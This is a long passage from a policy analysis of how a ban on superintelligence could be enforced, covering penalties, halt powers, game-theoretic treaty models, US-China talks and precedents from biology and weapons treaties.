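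Large companies can budget for penalties in the same way. Facebook set aside $3 billion in April 2019 for an expected privacy settlement with the US government. When news came in July that the settlement would be $5 billion, Facebook's share price rose.

A company cannot treat dissolution as a routine expense, but officials may be unwilling to impose it. In 2002 a jury convicted the accounting firm Arthur Andersen of obstructing justice in the Enron case. The firm gave up auditing public companies, and nearly all of its 28,000 American employees had to find other work. Three years later the Supreme Court overturned the conviction. Prosecutors became warier of destroying large firms. In 2012 the Justice Department settled a money-laundering case with the bank HSBC for $1.9 billion, about five weeks of the bank's profits. A House committee's staff later found that the department's leaders had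 overruled a recommendation to prosecute because they feared the effect on the financial system.

A leading AI company would be hard to close for similar reasons. Hospitals, banks and the armed forces might depend on its models, and somebody would have to take over the dangerous ones. If the company in the example thinks there is only a 1% chance that a government would dissolve it after catching it, the expected cost falls from $250 billion to $2.5 billion, half of what it hopes to gain. A $20 billion fine would be a better deterrent if officials would impose it nine times out of ten after catching the company, because its expected cost would be $9 billion.

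The best argument for the criminal penalties in the Sanders–Casar bill is that prison affects the people who make the decision, and a company cannot serve the sentence for them. But the criminologist Daniel Nagin, who has reviewed decades of research on deterrence, concludes that the certainty of being caught matters much more than the length of the sentence. Doubling a 20-year maximum would therefore probably deter less than doubling the number of inspectors.

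All of this assumes the violator expects an ordinary profit. A developer who believes the first superintelligence will be worth trillions of dollars, or will put its owner beyond the reach of any government, has no reason to fear a fine. The danger will not deter a developer who wrongly believes the system is safe. In both cases, officials need to be able to stop the work.

### Stopping the work before anyone is hurt

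In aviation, a stoppage can cost a company much more than a fine. The US Federal Aviation Administration grounded Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2019, after two crashes had killed 346 people. The grounding lasted 20 months and cost Boeing about $20 billion, while the criminal fine in its 2021 settlement was $244 million. The power to ground the aircraft was very effective, but the agency used it only after the second crash.

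| Power | How fast it could work | What it stops | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order a halt | Hours or days | Training or use of a particular model | Somebody inside the company has to carry it out |
| Seize the model | Days | Use of the copies that officials find | Officials may miss a copy, and now hold a dangerous model themselves |
| Delete the model | Days or weeks | Use of the deleted copies | Nobody can undo it or prove that no copy remains |
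| Withdraw a licence | Days or months | All the work the licence covers | Harmless products may stop too |
| Cut off chips | Hours for rented computing, years for owned chips | Growth in computing power | Chips already delivered keep working |

A halt is the best immediate response of these, because officials can reverse it if they were wrong. A regulator that can only destroy a model will hesitate longer than one that can pause it for a week. The emergency order in the FRONTIER Act and the shutdown power in the AI Kill Switch Act both provide for this kind of halt.

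Ordering a company to delete a model has a precedent in American consumer law. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, a photo-storage company, delete facial-recognition algorithms trained on customers' pictures without proper consent. Deleting a frontier model would make sense if it were too dangerous to keep, but investigators should examine it first because deletion destroys the evidence. Deletion is pointless once the public has downloaded the model.

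Cutting off chips is the main power one country has over developers in another. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres that Chinese customers rent, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that China could still buy Nvidia's second-tier H200 chip under licence but was ordering few while it tried to build its own. In July, Asia Times (2026) reported a consensus among Chinese commentators that more curbs would push Chinese firms towards self-sufficiency. If they are right, each new US restriction weakens this power. A government that wanted to keep chip controls as a punishment for breaking a future treaty would need China to keep buying American chips until then.

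### Military and intelligence work

Penalties and halts do not apply to work that the law exempts. The EU's AI Act exempts systems built or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by an army or a private contractor. If the contractor later sells the system for civilian use, the Act applies.

It is less clear whether an American ban would bind the federal government. Sanders and Casar write that "no person or entity" may develop superintelligence. American courts usually presume that "person" in a statute excludes the federal government, and whether "entity" includes it is open to argument. Congress would have to name the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to be sure of binding them.

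If a prohibition closes every commercial laboratory but exempts a military one, the researchers and chips that the companies no longer use become available to the military. Ending competition between companies might make an accident less likely. But a rival government would see that the people it fears most were continuing the dangerous work.

Governments are unlikely to accept a treaty that deprives their armed forces of AI altogether. A narrow exemption could let an army use permitted models for any lawful purpose but still hold it to the limit on training. A military exemption does less damage to a rule against misuse than to a limit on training. For example, a ban on letting customers carry out cyberattacks with AI still protects hospitals if a government agency may test the same abilities for defence.

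### Two countries and one ban

Suppose a country that builds forbidden AI alone gains an advantage worth 6, and its rival loses 6. The project also creates a risk of catastrophe, which lowers each country's payoff by 3. If both build, their advantages cancel out, but the race makes accidents more likely, so the risk lowers each country's payoff by 8.

| | B keeps the ban | B breaks the ban |
|---|---|---|
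| A keeps the ban | A: 0, B: 0 | A: −9, B: 3 |
| A breaks the ban | A: 3, B: −9 | A: −8, B: −8 |

Countries A and B both prefer a mutual ban to a race. But A does better by breaking the ban whatever B does. If B keeps the ban, A gets 3 by breaking it instead of 0. If B breaks the ban, A gets −8 by breaking it too, instead of −9. The same is true for B, so without some way to punish violations, both break the ban and end up with −8. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

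The result changes if both governments think the technology is more dangerous. Suppose one project does 7 units of harm to each country and a race does 12. Breaking the ban alone is then worth −1, so neither country wants to do it while the other complies. A country that expects its rival to cheat would still race, because racing is worth −12 and complying alone is worth −13. To comply, each country needs to be at least 50% sure that the other will too, and inspections can provide that confidence. An agreement is then much easier to keep, which is one reason evidence about the danger matters to diplomacy.

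A country may prefer a race to a ban if it expects to win and thinks the risk is small. If A expects an advantage of 4 from a race, subtracting 8 for the risk leaves −4, and it still prefers the ban. If it subtracts only 1 for the risk, it gets 3 and prefers to race. President Trump expressed both beliefs in his speech to the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026. He said that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and that the United States was ahead of China "by a lot", as Roll Call reported. Borenstein (2026), in *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*, reports that he also likened warnings about AI to failed predictions about climate change. A president who held both beliefs would not want a mutual ban, even if inspectors could verify it perfectly.

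### Detection and response time

Return to the table, where one project costs each country 3. If A breaks the ban and B finds out in time to build its own AI, both end up with −8. If *d* is the chance that B finds out in time, breaking the ban is worth

3(1 − d) − 8d = 3 − 11d

so A complies once *d* exceeds about 27%.

Whether inspectors find a secret project in time depends on how long the project takes and how quickly the rival can respond. Suppose the project needs 12 months, inspectors have a 10% chance of finding it each month, and the rival needs three months to respond. The inspectors then have nine months to find it, and a 1 − 0.9⁹, or 61%, chance of doing so.

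| Months the project needs | Months B needs to respond | Monthly chance of detection | Chance of detection in time | Value to A of breaking the ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3 | 10% | 61% | −3.7 |
| 12 | 10 | 10% | 19% | 0.9 |
| 4 | 3 | 10% | 10% | 1.9 |
| 4 | 3 | 30% | 30% | −0.3 |

Inspections that deter a slow project may therefore fail to deter a fast one. If AI shortens the project from 12 months to four, the monthly chance of detection must nearly triple to keep the ban stable.

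B could respond faster by keeping a research team and a data centre ready, but A might see such preparations as cheating. Sanctions that both countries had agreed in advance would be less provocative. Sabotage, which the MIRI draft would allow as a last resort, might be faster than building a rival system but could start a war.

False alarms are dangerous too. If inspectors wrongly reported a violation in 1% of months, there would be a 45% chance of at least one false report within five years. A government that started building as soon as it heard of a violation could begin the race both countries had wanted to avoid. Requiring a challenge inspection first would be safer, provided it took days and not months.

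### A ban in one country

A country can also impose a ban without waiting for its rivals, as the Sanders–Casar bill would. When the sponsors announced the bill on 3 September, Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, called it "a profound mistake". ITIF (2026) argues that a ban would give China a strategic advantage "without eliminating the underlying risks". Townhall, a conservative opinion site, argued similarly against an earlier proposal by Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez for a moratorium on new AI data centres, pointing out that China would invest $70 billion in data centres in a single year.

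An American ban could delay the risks, though ITIF is right that it would not eliminate them. Suppose China's best models are eight months behind, and that Chinese developers would progress at half speed without new American models and papers to learn from. They would need 16 months to reach where the Americans had stopped, and the most advanced AI in the world would improve at half its old rate after that. If American researchers and investors moved abroad and kept foreign developers at full speed, the delay would shrink to eight months. The United States would lose its lead in either case.

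How much work would move abroad depends on what the work needs. Researchers can take jobs abroad within weeks, but a large data centre cannot move, and a replacement needs chips and a great deal of electricity. The United States could refuse to export the chips, and the data-centre bill would have denied advanced chips to countries without comparable AI laws. A domestic ban with strict chip controls would therefore push much less work abroad than a ban alone, as long as foreign chips remained inferior. Bessent said in November that Chinese chipmakers were "probably many years behind".

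That estimate is hard to reconcile with the claim that the United States cannot risk pausing at all, because a country with a large lead can give up part of it and remain ahead. The stronger version of ITIF's argument is that leads are hard to measure and that the government might not know when to end a pause.

Supporters of a domestic ban also object to making it conditional on a treaty. Casar said in September that some people, including some in the tech industry, opposed a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. He replied that letting companies make voluntary commitments based on their own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry", according to Roll Call. This is a good argument against leaving safety to the companies, but it doesn't answer the question about China. To answer that, he would have to argue that the nearest danger comes from American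 laboratories because they are ahead, or that other countries will not give up work that the United States continues.

Regulation that delays research can have the same effect as a ban, in proportion to the delay. A company spending $10 billion on AI would not leave the country over an audit that costs $50 million a year. But a licensing authority that took six months to review each model would use up most of an eight-month lead.

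Whether a company can escape a rule by moving also depends on what triggers the rule. If a rule applies only to models trained in a country, a company can avoid it by training elsewhere. The EU's duties apply to any model on the European market, wherever it was trained, so a company that moves can avoid them only by giving up its European customers. But a rule tied to sales does not cover a model that a company builds abroad and uses only for its own research. To cover that work, regulators must also attach duties to the place where it happens, which gives companies a reason to move.

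### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Several American politicians wanted a deal with China before official dialogue began. In *Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks*, on 11 May 2026, Sanders asked Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, to let leading scientists share technical information and draw up "AI redlines" about dangerous behaviour. In September he urged the two presidents to agree on limits that included a ban on superintelligence. Khanna made a more modest request that month for an agreement on inspections and safety standards, which would fit either fixed prohibitions or a regulation-only approach.

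Each government at first suspected that calls for restraint served the other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) recounts that Trump dismissed fears about human extinction as a "sick conspiracy" to help China, while Chinese leaders and state-backed media described Amodei's warnings as fearmongering meant to help the United States. The payoff table predicts both suspicions, since each country would benefit if only the other stopped.

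Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. He told Trump that the two countries could "together guard against the misuse or malicious use of AI". They agreed on two things:

- a government dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November
- a channel through which each country could contact the other about serious AI incidents

The U.S.-China agreement to set up an AI safety channel did not limit what either country could build. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that by mid-November public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up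 AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, but that analysts valued the new working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating.

The two governments also used different terms. The White House announced a dialogue on "super intelligence", Trump's new name for all AI, and said that both sides had agreed to use the term. The Chinese version of the same sentence uses "AI". A treaty that banned "superintelligence" in the White House's sense would ban all AI, including chatbots.

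Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The same source adds that Trump had said in September he was reluctant to create new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue involves no commitment to slow development.

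Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for coordination to ensure that AI "always remains under human control", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The next day, Bessent said both presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how this will work.

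The Shenzhen understanding is the closest the two governments have come to accepting a red line, but it concerns the use of AI. Either army could build a system of any power and comply by having an officer approve the attack. The understanding is also easy for them to accept, since few commanders want a machine to start a war. China's government has asked for cooperation on safety more consistently than America's has, but in his public statements at the two meetings, Xi did not offer to stop any Chinese research.

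### Thirteen years of talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have spent much longer discussing weapons that select and attack targets without a human decision. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. After 13 years, the convention's members decided in Geneva on 21 November 2026 to begin work on international rules.

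The decision fell well short of what most of them wanted. Halfway through the conference, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). But the convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 members can block a proposal. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarizes a Guardian report, says an all-night session could not overcome Russia's objections. The members settled for a mandate "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may carry no legal obligations. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the result to American as well as Russian opposition. The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) observes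 that the reluctant states include those that have the technology.

Thirteen years would be far too long for a limit on frontier AI. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, a cap that negotiators set at the start would, by the end, permit systems that would originally have needed about 1.6 million times as much compute.

The Geneva talks may be a poor guide to how long two governments would need, because 128 states had to agree. The United States and China took four months, from May to September, to go from planning talks on AI risks to announcing an incident channel, but neither side gave up anything valuable. In Geneva, the states with the most to lose held out, and a treaty on frontier AI would need the consent of such states.

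Countries can negotiate a treaty faster without those that oppose it. In 1996, supporters of a ban on anti-personnel landmines gave up on the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons and negotiated a separate treaty in about 14 months. The United States, Russia and China never joined. The landmine treaty still did a great deal of good, because every country that stopped laying mines made its own land safer. But a superintelligence treaty without the United States and China would leave out the countries most likely to build superintelligence.

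## What earlier limits on scientific research achieved

The landmine treaty banned a weapon that armies had used for decades, but scientists and governments have sometimes tried to stop dangerous work while it was still in the laboratory. Biologists paused some of their own experiments in 1974, Britain set a limit on embryo research in 1990 that nobody could yet reach, and diplomats banned germ weapons without giving anyone the power to inspect for them.

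### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to cut DNA out of one organism and join it to the DNA of another, making what they called *recombinant DNA*. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus causes tumours in hamsters. Colleagues asked what would happen if the bacterium escaped, and Berg shelved the experiment.

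In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter in *Science* asking laboratories everywhere to put off two kinds of work: giving bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and joining DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria. Laboratories seem to have complied, even though the request had no legal force and nobody inspected them, so a breach would have come out only through gossip or a published paper.

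The pause lasted seven months. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and agreed to replace the pause with safety levels. Riskier experiments required more secure laboratories and bacteria less able to survive outside them. The participants also kept some experiments off limits, including copying genes from the most dangerous pathogens, although people often cite Asilomar as a success for regulation over prohibition. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which pays for much of American biology, turned the recommendations into guidelines that prohibited six kinds of experiment and set conditions for the rest.

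The guidelines applied only to institutions that took NIH money, and some researchers at those institutions broke them. In 1977 a San Francisco team racing to copy the rat insulin gene used a DNA carrier that NIH had not yet certified. The team destroyed the results and repeated the work with an approved carrier, and a journalist at *Science* revealed the episode later that year. In 1980 Martin Cline, a physician in Los Angeles, treated two patients abroad with recombinant DNA without his university's approval and lost federal grants as a result.

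By then NIH was loosening the rules. Tests had shown that the weakened laboratory bacteria survived poorly in the human gut, and no accident had occurred. From 1979 NIH could grant exceptions even to the prohibitions, and it exempted most routine work over the next few years. In 1982 American regulators approved human insulin made by engineered bacteria.

The pause worked well partly because scientists could study the danger without creating it, for example by feeding harmless bacteria to volunteers and measuring how long the bacteria survived. NIH could also amend its guidelines without going to Congress, so it revised the rules as the evidence changed.

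Parts of this system survive, including the local committees that review experiments for safety. The National Academies' *Supporting Responsible Innovation of Synthetic Cells* (2026) finds that rules written for recombinant DNA do not always fit newer work. Two artificial cells that do the same job can face different oversight because only one contains genetic material.

### Gain-of-function research

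A *gain-of-function* experiment gives an organism a new or stronger ability. The controversial ones make a virus deadlier or better at spreading, usually to learn which changes to watch for in nature. In 2011, teams in Rotterdam and Wisconsin adapted bird flu to spread through the air between ferrets. Flu researchers then voluntarily paused such work for about a year.

In October 2014, after US government laboratories had mishandled anthrax and found forgotten vials of smallpox earlier that year, the White House stopped new federal funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous to mammals. Privately funded work stayed legal. NIH halted 21 projects and later let ten of them resume.

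The pause ended in December 2017, when the health department began reviewing such proposals before funding them. Funding agencies decided which proposals to send for review and sent only a handful over the next few years.

One dispute shows how hard a breach can be to detect, even for the organization funding the work. In 2016 NIH decided that planned experiments on bat coronaviruses by the American non-profit EcoHealth Alliance and its partners in Wuhan fell outside the pause, but it required the researchers to stop and report if an altered virus grew much better than the original. In 2021 NIH told Congress that EcoHealth had not promptly reported an experiment in which mice infected with an altered virus became sicker than those infected with the original. EcoHealth denied breaking the terms. In January 2025 the government barred it from federal funding for five years.

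A stricter review policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order that called for an end to federal funding of "dangerous" gain-of-function research and gave officials 120 days to revise or replace the policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The officials missed the deadline, and Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts for NIH, told Reason (2025) that there was no practical reason for the delay.

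The replacement came on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) sorts experiments into two groups.

| | Dangerous gain-of-function research | Potential gain-of-function research |
|---|---|---|
| Test | Seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of one of seven outcomes, such as making a germ spread better or resist a vaccine | Could potentially lead to one of the same outcomes |
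| Further condition | Could seriously harm society | Could seriously harm society |
| Federal funding | Prohibited | Allowed after an independent body confirms that the work is not in the first group |

The prohibition is not completely fixed. Under a footnote to the definition, officials should weigh a project's possible contribution to medicines against the harm it might do. Deciding whether work is banned therefore requires some of the case-by-case judgement used in a licensing system. The policy also drops the lists of named germs that earlier policies used, which makes it harder to evade by choosing an unlisted germ but also harder for scientists to apply.

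Researchers classify their own proposals first. The independent body may audit up to a quarter of the "no" answers each year. If it audited a full quarter at random, a researcher who gave one false "no" a year would have a 68% chance (1 − 0.75⁴) of having at least one of them audited within four years. Penalties include loss of funding for up to five years. Anyone whose funded project turns dangerous must halt it at once and report it within 24 hours.

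The rule still binds only institutions that take federal funding. A university with federal grants must report dangerous work even when someone else pays for it, but a company that takes no federal money is only "strongly encouraged" to set up similar checks. According to the policy itself, stopping the research nationwide would take a new law. The policy also does not cover purely computational work, including the use of software to design new germs, unless a foreign organization on a government list of concerns is involved.

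Microbiologists have objected to the policy. Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology said that the government should invest in safer facilities and training "rather than taking the risk of prohibiting research to detect, prevent, and treat illness" (Infection Control Today, 2026). The old suspension also remains in place for federally funded work in the "potential" group until agencies publish their guidance, due by mid-January 2027, and the reviewers are ready. Officials expected the suspension to last about four months, but it will last at least twenty.

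### The 14-day limit on embryo research

A committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended Britain's limit on embryo research in 1984, six years after the first IVF baby was born, and Parliament made it law in 1990. Scientists may not keep a human embryo in the laboratory beyond 14 days, or beyond the appearance of the *primitive streak* if that comes sooner. The streak is a faint line of cells that marks the future axis of the body. After it forms, an embryo can no longer split into twins, so some ethicists treat the streak's formation as the start of an individual.

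Warnock admitted that the committee could have picked a limit other than 14 days, although it had not chosen the number at random. She wanted a limit that anyone could check. BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* (2026) quotes her: "everyone can count up to 14, and everyone can keep and examine records". The regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), licenses each project and inspects laboratories. Breaking the limit is a crime with a maximum sentence of ten years in prison.

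Many countries copied the rule, though no treaty required them to. In the United States no federal law sets the limit, but leading laboratories kept to it. There is no known serious breach in Britain.

For most of the rule's 36 years, however, scientists gave up nothing by obeying it. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent British ethics body, notes that for over 25 years there was no prospect of keeping an embryo alive in the laboratory past the 14-day limit. That changed only ten years ago, in 2016, when teams in New York and Cambridge grew embryos for 12 or 13 days and stopped.

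Pressure to move the 14-day limit on embryo research began almost immediately. In 2021 the main international society of stem-cell scientists dropped its blanket opposition to longer experiments. Bristows' *Human embryo research* reports that the Dutch government's health advisers have recommended a 28-day limit, and Progress Educational Trust's *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days* reports that the HFEA, the UK regulator, has done the same. Researchers want to study the two weeks after day 14, when many birth defects arise. Terminated pregnancies provide tissue from later stages, but very little from this period. The Progress Educational Trust, a charity that supports the change, says the limit also discourages projects that would stop just short of it.

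On 8 December 2026 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics (2026) recommended a new legal maximum of 30 days. Anyone who wanted to go past day 14 would have to justify a specific number of days, and the HFEA would make that number a condition of the licence. The proposal combines a fixed limit with licensing below it, much as the Sanders–Casar bill would for AI.

The reviewers considered options from a total ban on embryo research to removing the legal limit and letting the HFEA decide each case. The group's chair, Sarah Devaney, said that an upper limit made a "huge" contribution to public trust, according to 许 (2026), in *伦理机构建议英国放宽人类胚胎体外培养限制至30天*, a Chinese account of a report in *Science*. The group also considered a 56-day limit but found less public support for it. Ben Hurlbut, an American bioethicist, objected that useful discoveries do not justify abandoning an ethical boundary. He pointed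 out that doctors may not destroy part of a healthy volunteer's brain, even if the volunteer agrees and medicine would certainly benefit.

Hurlbut's objection has some force, because nearly every argument for 30 days would also support a later limit once scientists could reach it. But the number was always chosen partly for convenience, and Parliament would have to vote on each change, so the limit could not rise gradually without public notice.

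The more serious gap is in the definition of an embryo. In 2023 several teams built structures from stem cells, without eggs or sperm, that closely resemble embryos about 14 days old. British law does not treat these structures as embryos, so the limit does not apply to them. Scientists and ethicists wrote a voluntary code for this work in 2024.

### Gene-edited babies

Opposition to heritable genome editing, which changes DNA that children will pass on to their own children, was widespread well before anyone tried it in people. In October 2015 a UNESCO panel called for a halt (Genetic Literacy Project, *UNESCO bioethics panel calls for moratorium on human genome editing*, 2015). That December an international summit of scientists said clinical use would be irresponsible until it was safe and had broad social support.

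Chinese guidelines from 2003 forbade implanting gene-edited embryos but carried no criminal penalty. Despite the guidelines, He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, edited and implanted embryos to try to make the children resistant to HIV. His team forged an ethics approval, and in the autumn of 2018 one of the mothers gave birth to twin girls.

Several American scientists had known of He Jiankui's plans for months, and some had urged him to stop, but none of them made the plans public. The experiment was exposed in November 2018 by a reporter at *MIT Technology Review*, not by inspectors. The reporter found an entry for it in a Chinese register of clinical trials, and He Jiankui announced the births on YouTube the same day. He had wanted publicity, and a fertility clinic that wanted secrecy might have done the same thing without anyone finding out.

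He Jiankui's university dismissed him. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000, for practising medicine illegally. Two colleagues received shorter sentences. A third edited child had been born by then. In 2021 China amended its criminal code to make implanting edited embryos a crime punishable by up to seven years in prison.

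In March 2019, 18 scientists and ethicists called in *Nature* for a global moratorium on "all clinical uses of human germline editing", as quoted in Cátedra UNESCO de Bioética's *Adopt a moratorium on heritable genome editing*. Their proposal did not cover laboratory research on embryos. No treaty followed, and commercial interest is growing. In 2025 the American start-up Preventive raised about $30 million to study whether heritable editing could be made safe. Nobody has announced another edited baby, but that is weaker evidence of restraint than it would be if clinics had to admit inspectors.

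### Two weapons treaties

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans developing, producing and stockpiling germs or toxins "of types and in quantities" that have no peaceful or protective purpose. Its list of banned acts does not include research. A laboratory may grow anthrax to test a vaccine, so whether a culture is legal can depend on why it was grown. In the late 1990s the CIA built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomb, without live germs, to learn how to defend against it, and American officials disagreed about whether the treaty allowed that.

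The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. A country that suspects a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. While publicly supporting the treaty, the Soviet government built the largest germ-weapons programme in history, much of it inside an organization called Biopreparat that claimed to do civilian work. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists believed them.

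Firm proof of the Soviet biological weapons programme came in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violations in 1992. The programme had employed tens of thousands of people, so a large workforce can keep a secret for many years if the state controls who may leave. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention later spent six years negotiating an inspection system, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would fail to catch violators and would expose defence and commercial secrets.

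The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is much stronger. It created a permanent inspectorate in The Hague, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which visits military sites and ordinary chemical plants. By July 2023, its inspectors had confirmed the destruction of all declared stockpiles, over 72,000 tonnes.

The Chemical Weapons Convention allows research within numerical limits. A country may hold at most one tonne of the most dangerous chemicals, such as sarin, for medical, research and protective purposes. A research laboratory that makes less than 100 grams a year does not have to declare it. Like a compute threshold, these limits let small-scale work continue and focus inspections on quantities large enough for military use.

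Governments still broke the Chemical Weapons Convention. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but investigators found that its forces used sarin in 2017 and chlorine in 2018. Russia had just certified the end of its stockpile when agents poisoned a former spy in the English city of Salisbury in 2018 with Novichok, a nerve agent of Soviet origin. Members added Novichoks to the convention's strictest list the next year. Syria received a mild penalty for its attacks on civilians, the suspension of its voting rights in 2021.

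These breaches became known more through their victims than through routine inspections. Inspectors are good at counting what a government shows them. Members can also demand a challenge inspection of any site at short notice, but none has ever done so. The MIRI draft treaty relies on a similar power, and governments may be just as reluctant to use it.

### Mirror bacteria

In all these cases, somebody had done the work or was close to doing it when the argument over limits became urgent. Mirror bacteria are different because nobody knows how to make them. Many of life's molecules could exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like left and right hands, but living things use almost entirely one form of each. A *mirror bacterium* would use the opposite forms throughout.

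In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that mirror bacteria might evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants, as well as the viruses and microbes that keep ordinary bacteria in check. Some of them had tried to build such an organism. The US National Science Foundation had given $4 million towards that goal as recently as 2019, according to *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026). In The Scientist's *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn*, signatories stress that many breakthroughs were unforeseen and depended on free research, but they still want this one line of work stopped.

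Glickstein (2026), in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, puts the first mirror organism 10 to 30 years away. Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman (2025), in *Prevention Beats Nonproliferation*, estimate that a concerted effort costing $500 million to $1 billion might bring it sooner, but they know of nobody who is trying. By contrast, they write, governments tried to control nuclear weapons only after the United States had used them and other countries wanted them. A mirror bacterium would offer little in return for its risks. Its clearest use would be making mirror molecules for medicines, and chemists can already make those without it.

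The evidence for the danger is incomplete. Computer simulations suggest that few antibiotics would work on a mirror bacterium, but Ireland reports that its ability to evade immune systems is less certain, because some sugars that immune cells recognize already occur in both forms. A poll of 125 biosafety and policy professionals found notable uncertainty about the risk, according to the University of Kent's *A New Social Compact to Grapple with 'Mirror Life'*. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, has proposed experiments that would test the main claims without bringing anyone closer to a living mirror cell. These experiments would serve the same purpose as the tests on weakened bacteria in recombinant DNA research.

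Most of the disagreement concerns where to stop on the way to an organism.

| Possible line | Case for drawing it there | Case against |
|---|---|---|
| Making a living mirror organism | Almost nobody defends it | Scientists could finish every part and leave only the last step |
| Making a mirror *ribosome*, the machine that builds proteins in a cell | It would remove a major obstacle to a mirror organism | It could make mirror medicines cheaply outside any cell |
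| Making mirror molecules | It would stop progress at the source | They are useful and harmless in themselves |

The WHO's *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life* rules out the last option, since it does not regard mirror molecules as a concern. Companies already sell short strands of mirror DNA, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life*. The hard choice is whether to allow a mirror ribosome. Paul-Enguerrand Fady of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience told Ireland that he would rather nobody made one, but could accept it if scientists never put it in a living or synthetic cell. That would work only as long as everyone who had a mirror ribosome kept to this condition.

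Binding rules have been slow to follow. A 2025 conference at Asilomar produced a statement that nobody should create mirror life "unless future research convincingly demonstrates that it would not pose severe risks". UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. Several American funders said they would not pay for the work, while Britain's main public research funder only added mirror biology to a list of subjects open to misuse. The strongest step so far is the July 2026 American policy, which counts creating a mirror organism as dangerous gain-of-function research and so denies it federal money, though privately funded work remains lawful.

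A breach would be difficult to spot early. A project costing hundreds of millions of dollars would leave traces in grants, hiring and orders for mirror chemicals, but the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life* warns that each new mirror part lowers the cost and widens the range of people who could try. It adds that public health systems might fail to detect an escaped organism. *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, 2026) describes a possible way to detect one, but detection after a release could be too late.

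The board wants a global forum to define red lines. According to GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026), Gérard Escher, an adviser at a Geneva science-policy foundation, argues for a few clear, narrow lines instead of a sweeping framework. The record of the 14-day rule supports him, because people can tell whether they have crossed a narrow line, even though such lines leave gaps.

### Why some limits held

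Four explanations for why some limits held come up repeatedly: the forbidden work had little commercial value, outsiders could see a breach, few laboratories could do the work, and scientists agreed with the limit. The entries below are judgements, and several are arguable.

| Limit | Imposed by | Low commercial value | Visible breaches | Few capable laboratories | Scientists agreed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
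| Recombinant DNA pause, 1974–75 | Scientists | No | No | Yes | Mostly | Held for seven months, then became regulation |
| Gain-of-function funding pause, 2014–17 | US government | Yes | Partly, through grants | Yes | No | Held for federal money |
| 14-day limit, since 1990 | UK Parliament | Mostly | Yes, through records | Yes | Yes, until recently | Held |
| Heritable genome editing, since 2015 | Scientists and some governments | No | Only if somebody talks | No | Yes | One known offender |
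| Biological weapons, since 1975 | Treaty | Yes | No | No | Mostly | Large secret breach |
| Chemical weapons, since 1997 | Treaty with inspectors | Yes | Use yes, hidden stocks no | No | Yes | Mostly held, with deadly breaches |
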